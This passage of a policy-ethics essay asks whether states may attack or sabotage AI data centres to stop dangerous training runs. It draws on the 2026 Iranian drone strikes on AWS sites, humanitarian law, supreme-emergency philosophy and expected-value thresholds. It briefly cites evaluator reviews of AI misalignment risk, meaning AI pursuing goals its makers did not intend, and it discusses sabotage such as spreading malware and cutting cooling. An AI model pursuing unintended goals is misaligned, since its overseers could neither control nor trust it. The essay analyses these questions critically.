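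A state that attacks only because it fears a rival's lead must also show that it could not protect itself without attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and learn to counter its adversaries' new weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI. That strategy would do little against an uncontrolled superintelligence, but it weakens the case for attacking to avoid losing an advantage.

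The philosopher David Luban objects to a general rule allowing preventive war because every state could use it, and many have rivals they fear. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so China and Russia would find their best targets there. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the rule would apply to the United States too. An exclusive regime whose members keep training frontier AI could not accept this, because it would bomb outsiders for doing what its own laboratories do.

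### Making attackers answer for it

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) proposes a way to control this power without banning preventive force completely or letting each state decide for itself. A state planning preventive force would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to a later investigation by an impartial commission. After the attack, the commission would enter the attacked country and judge whether the danger had been real and the force proportionate. Attackers who had been wrong would face penalties, such as paying compensation, and governments that had opposed a justified action would bear some of the burden. If the Council failed to act, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies, but it would have the same duty to answer for the result.

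After a strike on a data centre, such a commission could establish whether the chips were there and what the engineers were planning. It could not establish whether the run would have ended in catastrophe, because the strike would have stopped it. The commission would therefore have to judge the attack on the evidence the attackers had at the time, so they would have to record and preserve that evidence. If a training run takes months, there would usually be time to hear the case before an attack. In an emergency, a cyberattack that paused the run could leave time for a hearing before anyone destroyed anything.

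In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane suggested that a fragile democracy could sign a contract in advance, authorising other democracies to intervene if, for example, soldiers overthrew its government. The idea suits AI projects well, though they weren't writing about weapons. A state could agree that named countries may disable any of its computing clusters above a certain size if it keeps inspectors out for, say, 30 days. Its government would choose who may act and under what conditions, whereas Article XII lets any member act on its own evidence. The contract would not cover states that hadn't signed it, and a government that signed under threat of sanctions would have given only weak consent.

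### Threats that nobody carries out

Article 2(4) bans the threat of force as well as its use, as the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* points out. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. States still practice nuclear deterrence despite that principle, so the law probably wouldn't stop MAIM. An unlawful threat also doesn't necessarily violate anyone's basic rights. For example, a warning from China that it would corrupt the software of an American training run in an empty stretch of Texas would put nobody in danger.

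Other threats make people insecure even if they are never carried out. The last option listed in Delaney's analysis is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across the country. If a state threatened this, the life of anyone on a ventilator would depend on foreign officials' restraint, which Henry Shue does not consider real security. Threatening to destroy a data centre that also runs hospital systems, or a power station that supplies a city, raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

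The threat could end in an attack even if officials expect never to carry it out. If the chance is just 2% a year, it is about one in three over 20 years. Preparing a credible cyberattack also means hiding malicious software in a rival's power network beforehand, where a mistake or another hacker could set it off.

The United States and China could at least threaten each other in return. A small country that has joined neither side's coalition would have no such protection, and under Article XII a single member could decide that the country was guilty. Its government might abandon harmless projects, such as a national cloud for its universities, to avoid suspicion. A regime that relies on threats could reduce this fear by publishing a list of what it will never attack, starting with power grids and the computers that hospitals use, and by showing its evidence to someone other than the attacker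 before any attack.

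## Can a data centre be attacked without violating civilians' basic rights?

Nobody has yet bombed a data centre to stop a training run, but Iran has attacked data centres for other reasons. In March 2026 its drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, this was the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

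### What the drones hit

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and accounts differ on the date of the strikes that followed. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that drones struck the UAE before sunrise on 1 March. UNIDIR dates all three strikes to that day, while *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) dates them to 2 March.

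Amazon's own notices are a better guide. One of them, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, puts the first hit at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March (4:30 p.m. in the UAE). Snowflake's customer status page, *AWS* (2026), records an outage beginning within five minutes of that. Problems in Bahrain started the next morning, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of Amazon's updates. Amazon then confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that another had landed near its site in Bahrain. It is less clear whether the second UAE site was hit on 1 or 2 March.

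Banking apps, payment platforms and delivery services failed. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and call centre went down for about 48 hours, but its cash machines, cards, branches and web banking kept working, according to its press release (ADCB, 2026). Three other lenders had interruptions, although The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) cautioned that the damage at Amazon might not have caused the banks' problems. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reported that millions of people woke up unable to pay for a taxi or check their bank balance, which is probably exaggerated, since at least one big bank's cards kept working.

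Amazon took much longer to recover than the banks. Cloud customers often keep copies of their data in several separate sites, called availability zones, within one region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drones defeated this safeguard by disabling two of the UAE's three zones at once. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Amazon said in September that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. By then, most customers had restored their systems elsewhere. The March strikes may not explain all the damage in Bahrain. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, described a second strike there around 1 April, and Iran claimed another in July.

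Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces, and claimed that the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The US military does run some of its work on AWS, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), but nobody has published evidence that it used these buildings. In April the Guards described strikes on Amazon and the software company Oracle as a response to the killing of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).

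### When a civilian building becomes a target

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, governs how armies fight, regardless of who started the war. It forbids them to target civilian objects, defined as anything that is not a military objective. A data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

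In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write that a data centre plainly contributes to military action if it processes military intelligence or runs targeting software, but not if it stores the personnel files of park rangers. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough by itself, and neither is the fact that someone once trained a military AI model there, because the building has to serve the military now or be due to do so.

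An attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian. Iran's stated reason therefore counts against it, since a commander has to find out what a building does before firing at it. Analysts at RUSI think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether either enemy was using the sites for military work. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) adds that cloud companies move work between buildings as demand changes and, for good security reasons, hide where it runs. An honest attacker would seldom know enough to overcome the presumption, which would therefore protect nearly every shared data centre, including some that do help an army.

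Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, on the legal blog Opinio Juris, call the Gulf strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt say the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that the public evidence is too thin for a definitive judgment. Unless Iran had intelligence it has not disclosed, Moffet and Travers seem closer to the truth, because a site is presumed civilian when there is doubt. The same standard applies to the United States and Israel, which reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

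### Which harms an attacker must count

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a real military objective is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause excessive civilian deaths, injuries or damage compared with the military advantage. RUSI analysts describe the rule as requiring the military benefit to exceed the civilian harm, but the legal wording is looser because it forbids only "excessive" harm, and there is no common unit for comparing harm with military benefit.

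Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count harm to the civilian servers in a data centre that also serves an army. In the American and Israeli view, the attacker may ignore them because the whole building becomes a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count them. Moffet and Travers argue that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate either way, because a bomb can't pick out the military servers. They cite the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, but the passage concerns hackers who could have used a more precise method, so it is weaker support for condemning a bombing when no such method exists.

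Experts also disagree about how backups affect military advantage. UNIDIR says an attacker must assess the advantage without considering copies elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that backups don't stop a building from being a target, but they think backups reduce the advantage, and so the amount of civilian harm an attacker may cause. Their view makes more sense, because destroying one of five copies of a military database achieves little and should not justify cutting off a hospital.

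The people who rely on a data centre may live hundreds of kilometres from it. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, attackers must count foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage among them, such as harm to patients who lose critical care. Trouble reaching a bank account doesn't count unless it leads to something like severe hunger. Lawyers haven't settled whether losing the use of a system counts if nothing physical follows. Moffet and Travers worry more about water, desalination and electricity, which often depend on software in data centres. They suggest that attacks could also breach the separate ban on destroying things that civilians need to survive.

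The human-rights floor gives a similar answer in most cases. Losing a banking app for two days did not threaten anyone's subsistence as long as the cash machines worked, but losing a health ministry's X-ray software for two months could. But the law holds attackers responsible only for effects they could foresee, and cloud companies keep their customer lists secret, so an attacker who knows little about a data centre may have to count less harm. A regime that claims a right to rule can't take advantage of its own ignorance in this way, so if it cannot find out whether a data centre runs a hospital's systems, it should assume that the data centre does.

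### Attacking a training site in peacetime

A government trying to prevent superintelligence, rather than weaken an army, might attack a site where a company is training a forbidden model. Whether it may use force is a separate question. On Klonowska and Schmitt's account, hostilities between two states start an armed conflict, so the law of armed conflict would apply from the first missile.

The law on military targets fits this case badly. A commercial training run contributes nothing to military action, and destroying it brings no military advantage if nobody is fighting. On a strict reading, a data centre training an extremely dangerous AI system would be a protected civilian object, while a warehouse of servers storing drone footage would be a lawful target. The attacker could argue that the data centre's purpose is military because its government plans to use the finished system as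 a weapon. That would require evidence of the plan, since a speculative contribution to military action is not enough. If the only fear is loss of control, there is no such plan to find.

The people inside are also hard to treat as fighters. Hickey and colleagues explain that, under the Red Cross committee's test, an act counts as taking a direct part in hostilities only if it is likely to cause harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to support one side of a conflict against the other. An engineer training a general-purpose model doesn't meet the last condition, even if she is reckless.

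Ordinary human-rights law is therefore the better guide. It allows killing only as a last resort and requires police to plan their operations to keep bystanders safe. A close precedent is the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, when Chechen gunmen held more than 900 people hostage. Russian forces pumped in a gas to knock out the gunmen, and about 130 hostages died. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use gas, because the hostages faced a real risk of mass death, but held that Russia had violated their right to life by planning the rescue and medical care badly.

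So human-rights law does not forbid every operation that may kill innocent people. By the court's reasoning, attackers would have to show that the danger was real and pressing, and that they had done what they could to get the staff out. A data-centre attack would be harder to justify than the gas, because the state used the gas to try to save hostages whom the gunmen were threatening to kill, whereas the cleaners in a data centre would be in no immediate danger unless someone attacked.

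The families of staff killed in an attack on a data centre might not be able to sue. In 1999 NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, killing 16 staff. The European Court of Human Rights refused in 2001 to hear a case brought by relatives, because the dead had not been within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. The staff still had a right to life, and a human-rights floor would protect people in their position even if no court would hear the case.

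### A desert site and a shared cloud

Two hypothetical data centres each have 100,000 H100 chips. One is in a desert, generates its own electricity, only trains models and has 40 people on its night shift. The other is on the edge of a city and rents its chips to thousands of customers, one of whom is using them for a forbidden training run.

The attackers could telephone the desert site an hour beforehand and tell everyone to leave. The law of armed conflict already requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Nobody could move the servers holding the chips in an hour, because they weigh more than 1,600 tonnes altogether. Someone could carry off the model's weights on a hard drive, but the attackers would have to assume that copies existed elsewhere anyway. The warning might let air defences prepare, which matters against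 a great power but much less against a country with few missiles. If everybody gets out, the attack destroys billions of dollars' worth of property but violates nobody's basic rights.

An hour's warning at the city site would save the staff but not the patients whose hospitals kept records and diagnostic software there. Moving those systems can be slow or impossible. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice from the database company MongoDB to its customers, listed systems in Bahrain that could neither run nor move to another region, and the problem was still unsolved in September. Bombing a site like this would probably fall below the floor if the attackers knew that hospitals depended on it and had no working substitute.

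A regime with inspectors would at least know more than Iran did about who depends on a data centre. Inspectors could keep a list of essential users at the monitored facilities in the MIRI draft, though concentrating the chips there would also make more hospitals depend on each building. The regime would know least about countries that refuse inspections, which are the ones it is most likely to attack.

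### Sabotage that spreads

Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that hackers could sometimes disable military users' access and leave everyone else's running. In the shared cloud, saboteurs could likewise spoil a single customer's training run. But malicious software can spread beyond its target. Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, infected tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, though it did little harm there because its makers had designed it to damage only one kind of installation. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukrainian accounting software and crippled the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a hospital system in Pennsylvania. It caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

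A cyberattack that must be directed by hand at one customer's account and can't copy itself is usually much safer for civilians than a missile. Self-spreading code may be more dangerous to them than a missile, which damages only a limited area. The method of attack matters less if the saboteurs target the building's shared systems. Switching off the cooling in a shared data centre stops the software of a hospital that relies on it, just as bombing would, although the staff survive and engineers may be able to repair the damage sooner.

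### Building away from cities

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres far from cities. The law of armed conflict supports this, because it requires states to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attack. Moffet and Travers compare a military data centre to a munitions factory, which a state may not put in a residential area. They also note that most data centres are already in thinly populated industrial zones. In the Gulf, the wider disruption came from failed services, and moving the buildings into the desert would not have prevented it.

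Whether an attack on a data centre harms civilians depends more on what runs there than on where it stands. South Korea's armed forces keep their documents in a separate defence data centre, and when North Korean hackers attacked it in 2017 they did not affect civilian services, according to Klonowska and Schmitt. Hickey and colleagues doubt that many technology companies could separate military from civilian work, because governments often buy the same products as everyone else. Training is easier to separate because it doesn't need to be near users, as a chatbot does to answer quickly, and a training run can fill a whole site for months. Owners would lose some income if they couldn't rent out the chips between runs, but that is a modest price for keeping patients' care from depending on a site that might be attacked.

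Separating training sites from civilians and the services they rely on could make governments readier to attack, since they would expect fewer deaths. They might misjudge the retaliation. A government could also defeat the arrangement by moving hospital records into its training site as a shield. It would share the blame for any harm to patients, but the attackers would still have to take that harm into account. Owners may prefer to fortify their data centres rather than build them far from civilians. By September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. An attacker would need heavier bombs to reach them, and the staff would find it harder to escape.

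### "Subject to mission requirements"

The MIRI draft requires limiting harm to essential services only where this is practical and the mission allows it. The law of armed conflict also has a rule of proportionality, under which an army must call off an attack if its precautions would still leave excessive civilian harm, even if this means that the mission fails. The draft's defenders can say that the law's separate duty to take precautions is no stricter than the draft's, since it requires only feasible precautions and armies may consider the success of their operation in deciding what is feasible.

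Article XII has a proportionality condition too, but almost any number of dead patients can look proportionate when the aim is to prevent human extinction. A firmer clause would forbid members to attack a data centre that hospitals, water supplies or emergency services depend on until those services have working substitutes. Members could still sabotage the forbidden run by hacking, or cut the power to the machines doing it. If neither worked and the run would finish before the substitutes were ready, the clause would require members to let it finish.

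## Can the danger of catastrophe justify going below the floor?

Suppose members spare a shared data centre because hospitals depend on it, and the forbidden training run inside then produces a system that kills everyone, including the patients. It is hard to believe that a moral minimum could require this. Philosophers of war have debated for nearly fifty years the similar question of whether a country facing something as terrible as Nazi rule may deliberately kill civilians to escape it.

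### Walzer and the bombing of German cities

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer borrowed the term "supreme emergency" from Churchill and applied it only to dangers that are both close and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". A government about to lose a province doesn't meet the second condition, and one that fears a monstrous enemy might appear in twenty years doesn't meet the first.

His main example is Britain between the fall of France in 1940 and the summer of 1942. No British army could reach Germany, and British bombers flew effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that even among planes that attacked their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. The bombers could hit a city but rarely a particular factory. Late in 1940 the government began aiming at city centres, and by 1942 it was targeting working-class housing. By the end of the war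 the raids had killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

Walzer thinks Britain's early raids on German cities were justified because a Nazi victory looked near, its consequences would have been immeasurably bad, and Britain had no other way of attacking Germany. He pictures a leader who commits a definite crime, killing innocent people, in the hope of preventing that evil, and he allows this only if the leader has looked hard for alternatives. He thinks the justification ended in 1942, once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war. Churchill admitted that July that Britain now had other options, but the raids went on, and the great majority of the victims died after the justification had ended.

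Walzer argues that the victims never lost their rights. A leader who orders the killing may be doing what he must, but he still commits a crime and carries the guilt for it. After the war Britain gave its other leading commanders seats in the House of Lords and passed over Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command. Walzer sees this as a way of admitting that the killing was wrong, although Churchill, who had approved it, was not slighted in this way.

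Rawls (1995), in *50 Years After Hiroshima*, accepted nearly the same exception for what he called extreme crisis. He thought Germany could not be allowed to win for two reasons: the place of constitutional democracy in European culture, and the peculiar evil of Nazism, whose leader accepted no political relationship with his enemies. Against a more moderate enemy, he thought, a democracy might do better to accept defeat. His exception lasted until Russia had beaten off the first German assault in 1941, or at the latest until Stalingrad, and it never covered the American bombing of Japan. Rawls also thought leaders should settle their principles before a war, because during one, moral limits easily become just more considerations to weigh.

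Medina objects in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach* that the exception treats innocent people purely as means, which Rawls's own theory of justice forbids.

### A danger with no enemy

The philosopher Daniel Statman noticed that the usual examples of supreme emergency involve a threatened community, a hostile agent, and victims who belong to the hostile side. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asks whether the exception still applies when nobody is hostile. In his test case, farming families live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly flu virus is emerging among them. They know nothing about it, and the only way to save another community is to isolate them or force dangerous drugs on them.

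Sandin concludes that Walzer's argument can extend to the flu, since a disease can destroy a community just as an army can, but he doubts the argument itself. Walzer treats the survival of a community as worth more than the combined lives of its members. That seems to permit saving one small community by killing a much larger number of people spread across many others, as long as none of the others disappears.

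An accident with superintelligence would be more like the flu than like the Nazis. The engineers would mean no harm, and an attack or an embargo would hurt many people in countries that had no part in the project. But Sandin's objection about communities doesn't apply to extinction, which would end all of them. Christopher Toner, one of Walzer's critics, reads him as holding that a moral rule may lapse when keeping it would help destroy morality itself. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds this unintelligible, since people went on making moral choices even in Nazi and Soviet camps. Extinction would give a literal meaning to an idea that otherwise sounds overblown, because it would leave nobody to make moral choices.

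Another objection comes from Coady (2004), who asks in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* why only states may use the exception. A rebel movement may also speak for a people, and a huge corporation may support many lives. As Primoratz explains, Coady thinks that each extension makes the exception less rare, and its rarity made it believable, so he would allow no exceptions. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's version as tightly limited. But Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, criticizes Walzer and still concludes that the exception can justify terrorism against innocent people, which is the kind of extension that worried Coady. Primoratz tries to prevent this with a narrower exception, under which he would consider deliberate attacks on civilians only to stop a people from being exterminated or expelled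 from its land.

His list is useful for AI because it excludes most of the reasons people give for nonproliferation. Human extinction would clearly count, but a rival's lead in AI, the loss of an industry, and even the loss of political independence would not.

Bombing a data centre would also differ from the bombing of Hamburg, because the patients' deaths would be a foreseen side effect of destroying the chips. British planners made civilians suffer in order to break their morale. The ordinary rules of war already allow some foreseen deaths, and Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that leaders therefore have room to act in a crisis without aiming at civilians. An embargo that works through civilians' misery is much closer to the bombing of Hamburg, and would need a much stronger excuse.

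### Where the threshold lies

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Those who make exceptions for extreme cases are called threshold deontologists, and a floor with an emergency exception is a version of their position. They have difficulty saying where the threshold lies. If killing an innocent person is permitted to save a million people but not to save 999,999, a single additional life decides whether the killing is wrong. Sandin mentions a related worry, that officials who accept extreme measures in extreme cases will start to see more cases as extreme. Another critic, Stephen Nathanson, observed that many Americans would have thought the phrase "supreme emergency" fit their situation after the attacks of September 2001, which fell far short of Walzer's standard.

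The size of the stakes makes this difficulty much worse for AI. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a planner who accepts 100,000 deaths whenever this saves more lives in expectation would do so for any reduction in extinction risk greater than 1 in 82,000, or about 0.0012 percentage points. If counting future generations puts a hundred times as many people at stake, that threshold falls to 1 in 8.2 million. No forecaster can detect changes that small, so expected value alone would leave no floor in place.

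One repair is to demand a large multiple, such as 1,000 lives saved in expectation for every life taken. Accepting 100,000 deaths would then require a reduction in risk of about 1.2 percentage points. At 10,000 to one it would require about 12 points, which is more than the whole risk on many estimates. Choosing 1,000 rather than 500 is morally arbitrary, but tolerably so, since lawmakers choose speed limits and voting ages the same way. The bigger weakness is that the person who wants to act also supplies the estimate. That is a good reason to add conditions that a large estimate can't satisfy by itself, such as Walzer's requirement that the danger be close.

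### What the law allows in an emergency

Governments dealt with a similar problem when they wrote human rights treaties, and their main solution was to divide rights into two groups. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may suspend some of its obligations in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must tell the other parties which obligations it has suspended and why. It may never suspend others, including the right to life and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment. Applied to things an AI regime might ask its members to do, this gives roughly the following:

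| Measure | Position in a genuine emergency |
|---|---|
| Stopping researchers from publishing or travelling | Allowed for as long as strictly necessary |
| Intercepting private messages | Allowed within the same limit |
| Detaining a suspected chip smuggler | The committee that monitors the Covenant insists that a court must still be able to rule on the detention |
| Punishing research that was legal at the time | Never allowed |
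| Torturing an engineer to find a hidden cluster | Never allowed |
| Killing people arbitrarily | Never allowed |

The Covenant is looser than the floor in one respect. Its ban on forced labour doesn't cover service in an emergency that threatens the community, so a government could perhaps conscript scientists to work on AI safety.

The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984 and which are influential but not binding, interpret Article 4 strictly. They require an exceptional danger that is actual or imminent and affects the whole population, and they rule out measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". When many governments suspended rights because of Covid-19 in 2020, people were already dying. A government that locked up researchers based on a forecast would have a much weaker case, though one that learned a dangerous system had escaped its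 developers' control would have a strong one. Article 4 also concerns a state's duties to people under its own authority, so it doesn't give a coalition permission to hurt people abroad.

The word "arbitrarily" leaves some room for exceptions. The committee calls a killing arbitrary if it has no basis in law, is out of proportion to its aim, or is unnecessary because something less harmful would have worked. A lawyer could argue that killing some patients to save humanity is not arbitrary on any of these grounds. Germany's Constitutional Court resisted this kind of argument in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The judges held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects in an effort to save others, even if the passengers are likely to die anyway. But they left open whether the same rule would apply if an attack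 aimed to destroy the whole political community.

The International Court of Justice came closer to recognising a supreme emergency in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It said that using them would generally break the law of armed conflict, but that it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three of those who voted against it thought the use of nuclear weapons unlawful in every case. The opinion only weakly supports an override, because the court declined to answer the question and was considering a state under attack. Still, humanity's survival matters at least as much as any state's, so a court that would not rule out nuclear weapons to save a state might well hesitate to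 rule out an override to save humanity.

### How close and how likely

Estimates of the danger vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Scher and colleagues cite higher estimates, for a somewhat broader kind of catastrophe, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20% in 2023) and Anthropic's Dario Amodei (10–25%).

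All of these predate the AI systems of 2026. The superforecasters also expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and it did in 2025. That is a reason to distrust their predictions about timing, though they could still be right about extinction.

The disagreement restrains Walzer's leader but not the planner who counts expected lives. Even a 0.38% chance amounts to 31 million expected deaths, so the planner would kill 100,000 people to remove it.

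These figures also describe the total risk from everyone's AI over many decades, while an attack or an embargo targets one project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10% risk is spread evenly over 1,000 large training runs. Stopping one run removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, and less if another company soon repeats it. An official who cites the 10% to justify bombing a single building would overstate the benefit by a factor of 1,000.

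The best outside evidence on how close a catastrophe is comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

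In a second review in November, METR saw internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had the most informative evidence redacted, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

By METR's assessment, Anthropic's models did not pose a danger that was close in Walzer's sense that autumn, but the main reason for that reassurance weakens as the models improve. Other developers' models, or models that outsiders haven't seen, could be more dangerous. The redactions also matter because if a government declared an AI emergency, much of the evidence would probably be secret, and the people whose rights it suspended would have to take its word.

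A danger can also be serious without ever being imminent. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year would never look like an emergency, but it adds up to about 26% over thirty years. A rule of waiting until the last minute handles this badly. This kind of risk is a reason to act early with measures that stay above the floor, such as counting chips and inspecting data centres, but it doesn't show that killing people in an ordinary year would be justified.

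### Would it work, and is it the last resort?

Sandin also discusses the philosopher Brian Orend's view that leaders in a supreme emergency do wrong whatever they choose and can at best have an excuse. Orend still proposes rules for them, including last resort, a public declaration, and a reasonable probability of success. Sandin replies that people who only wanted to survive would try anything, even a drug almost certain to fail. He thinks requiring a reasonable probability of success makes sense as a moral rule, because it would be wrong to expose the farming families to great danger to reduce everyone else's risk very slightly.

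An AI regime would badly need that rule, because an attack that drives a project into hiding can make things worse. Suppose a strike that kills 100,000 people has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point. On average the strike lowers the risk by 0.2 points and so saves 16.4 million lives. The planner therefore approves it, despite the 40% chance that the killing would make extinction more likely. Anyone who proposes to go below the floor should have to show strong evidence that the measure will work, not only a favourable average.

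Norway in 1940 is an example of what happens otherwise. Churchill was already describing Britain's situation as a supreme emergency in 1939, before its army had fought a battle. He wanted to mine the coastal waters of neutral Norway to cut off the iron ore that Germany shipped through them. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and the Germans, who had followed months of British debate about the plan, invaded the next day. They occupied Norway and kept their ore supply for the rest of the war. Walzer accuses Britain of overriding the Norwegians' rights "at the first minute rather than the last". He also denies that a country may violate innocent people's rights merely to reduce its risks, however just its cause. Expected-value arguments about AI nearly always concern this kind of risk reduction.

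Whether killing is a last resort also depends on who is causing the danger. American officials defended the atomic bombing of Hiroshima by arguing that an invasion or more firebombing would have killed far more people. Walzer answers that the Americans themselves were threatening those deaths, since they could have offered Japan terms short of unconditional surrender. Similarly, until members of an exclusive regime stop their own race to build superintelligence, they can't plead that an outsider's project forces them to kill. International law has a related rule that a state can't plead necessity if it helped to create the situation. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would both have stopped their own projects, so their claim to be acting as a last resort would be much stronger.

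### An emergency that lasts for decades

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last for decades, whereas Britain's emergency lasted two years. If enforcement killed 100,000 people a year for thirty years, it would kill three million. To save as many lives as it took, in expectation, it would still only have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 2,700. A planner who relied on this calculation could keep justifying more deaths for as long as the halt went on.

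Courts have not reliably stopped long emergencies either. Israel proclaimed a state of emergency in 1948, and its parliament was still renewing it in the 2020s. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain suspended the right to liberty so that it could hold foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency and said it had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. It still ruled against the detentions, because Britain had treated foreigners more harshly than British suspects who were just as dangerous. The court protected the detainees by reviewing whether the detentions were justified, while the requirement that an emergency exist did little to limit the government.

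Walzer wrote that nuclear weapons had turned supreme emergency into "a permanent condition", and he reluctantly accepted the threat to destroy cities as a way of living with it, partly because the threat kills nobody as long as it works. If governments had to kill millions from time to time to make the threat believable, he thought, nobody would accept deterrence for long. He also held that leaders must look for ways out and take risks to find them. By these standards, a permanent AI emergency might excuse a standing threat but not a steady toll of deaths, and members would have to use the halt to work on whatever would let them end it.

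Emergency programmes can also outlive the danger that started them. The refugee scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress. By then the scientists no longer controlled the project, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan. Einstein later said that he would "never have lifted a finger" had he known how little progress the Germans would make.

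### The case for an override

The best argument for going below the floor relies on the same rights as the floor itself. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause extinction. States must protect people even from threats to life that their own officials didn't create, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty in a case about a natural disaster. The threat doesn't have to be imminent, since the UN's Human Rights Committee has considered deaths that rising seas might cause in 10 to 15 years. The precautionary principle applies when the science is uncertain, and a state is also responsible for dangers that begin on its territory and hurt people abroad.

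Lawyers disagree about several of these steps, particularly how far the precautionary principle binds states, but the conclusion is plausible. If it is right, a government that ignores a dangerous project in its own territory also violates a basic right, so there are rights on both sides.

This duty is still not enough to justify going below the floor. It requires states to license, supervise and punish, and Druzin and colleagues leave its exact form open. In its 1998 judgment in Osman, a British case, the European Court said that police must protect life within the legal limits on their powers. The right to life obliges states to prevent deaths, but it also forbids them to kill arbitrarily. The duty applies first to a government's own companies, so the United States would have to regulate American laboratories long before the duty could bear on bombing a foreign one.

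A better argument for the extreme case rests on the risks to the people the attack would hurt. Suppose that bombing the shared data centre would kill one in fifty of the patients who depend on it, while the training run has a 10% chance of killing everybody. Each patient faces a 2% risk from the attack and a 10% risk from letting the run finish, so the attack is in her own interest. The bombing of Hamburg could hardly have been in the interest of a family living there. If the attack were certain to kill the patient, it would take away her 90% chance of living, and she would have every reason to object. If the run were certain to kill everyone within days, even a fatal attack would take only those days from her. An override therefore becomes easier to justify as the danger from one particular project approaches certainty. A small cut in a large, vague risk doesn't justify it in the same way.

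### The case against

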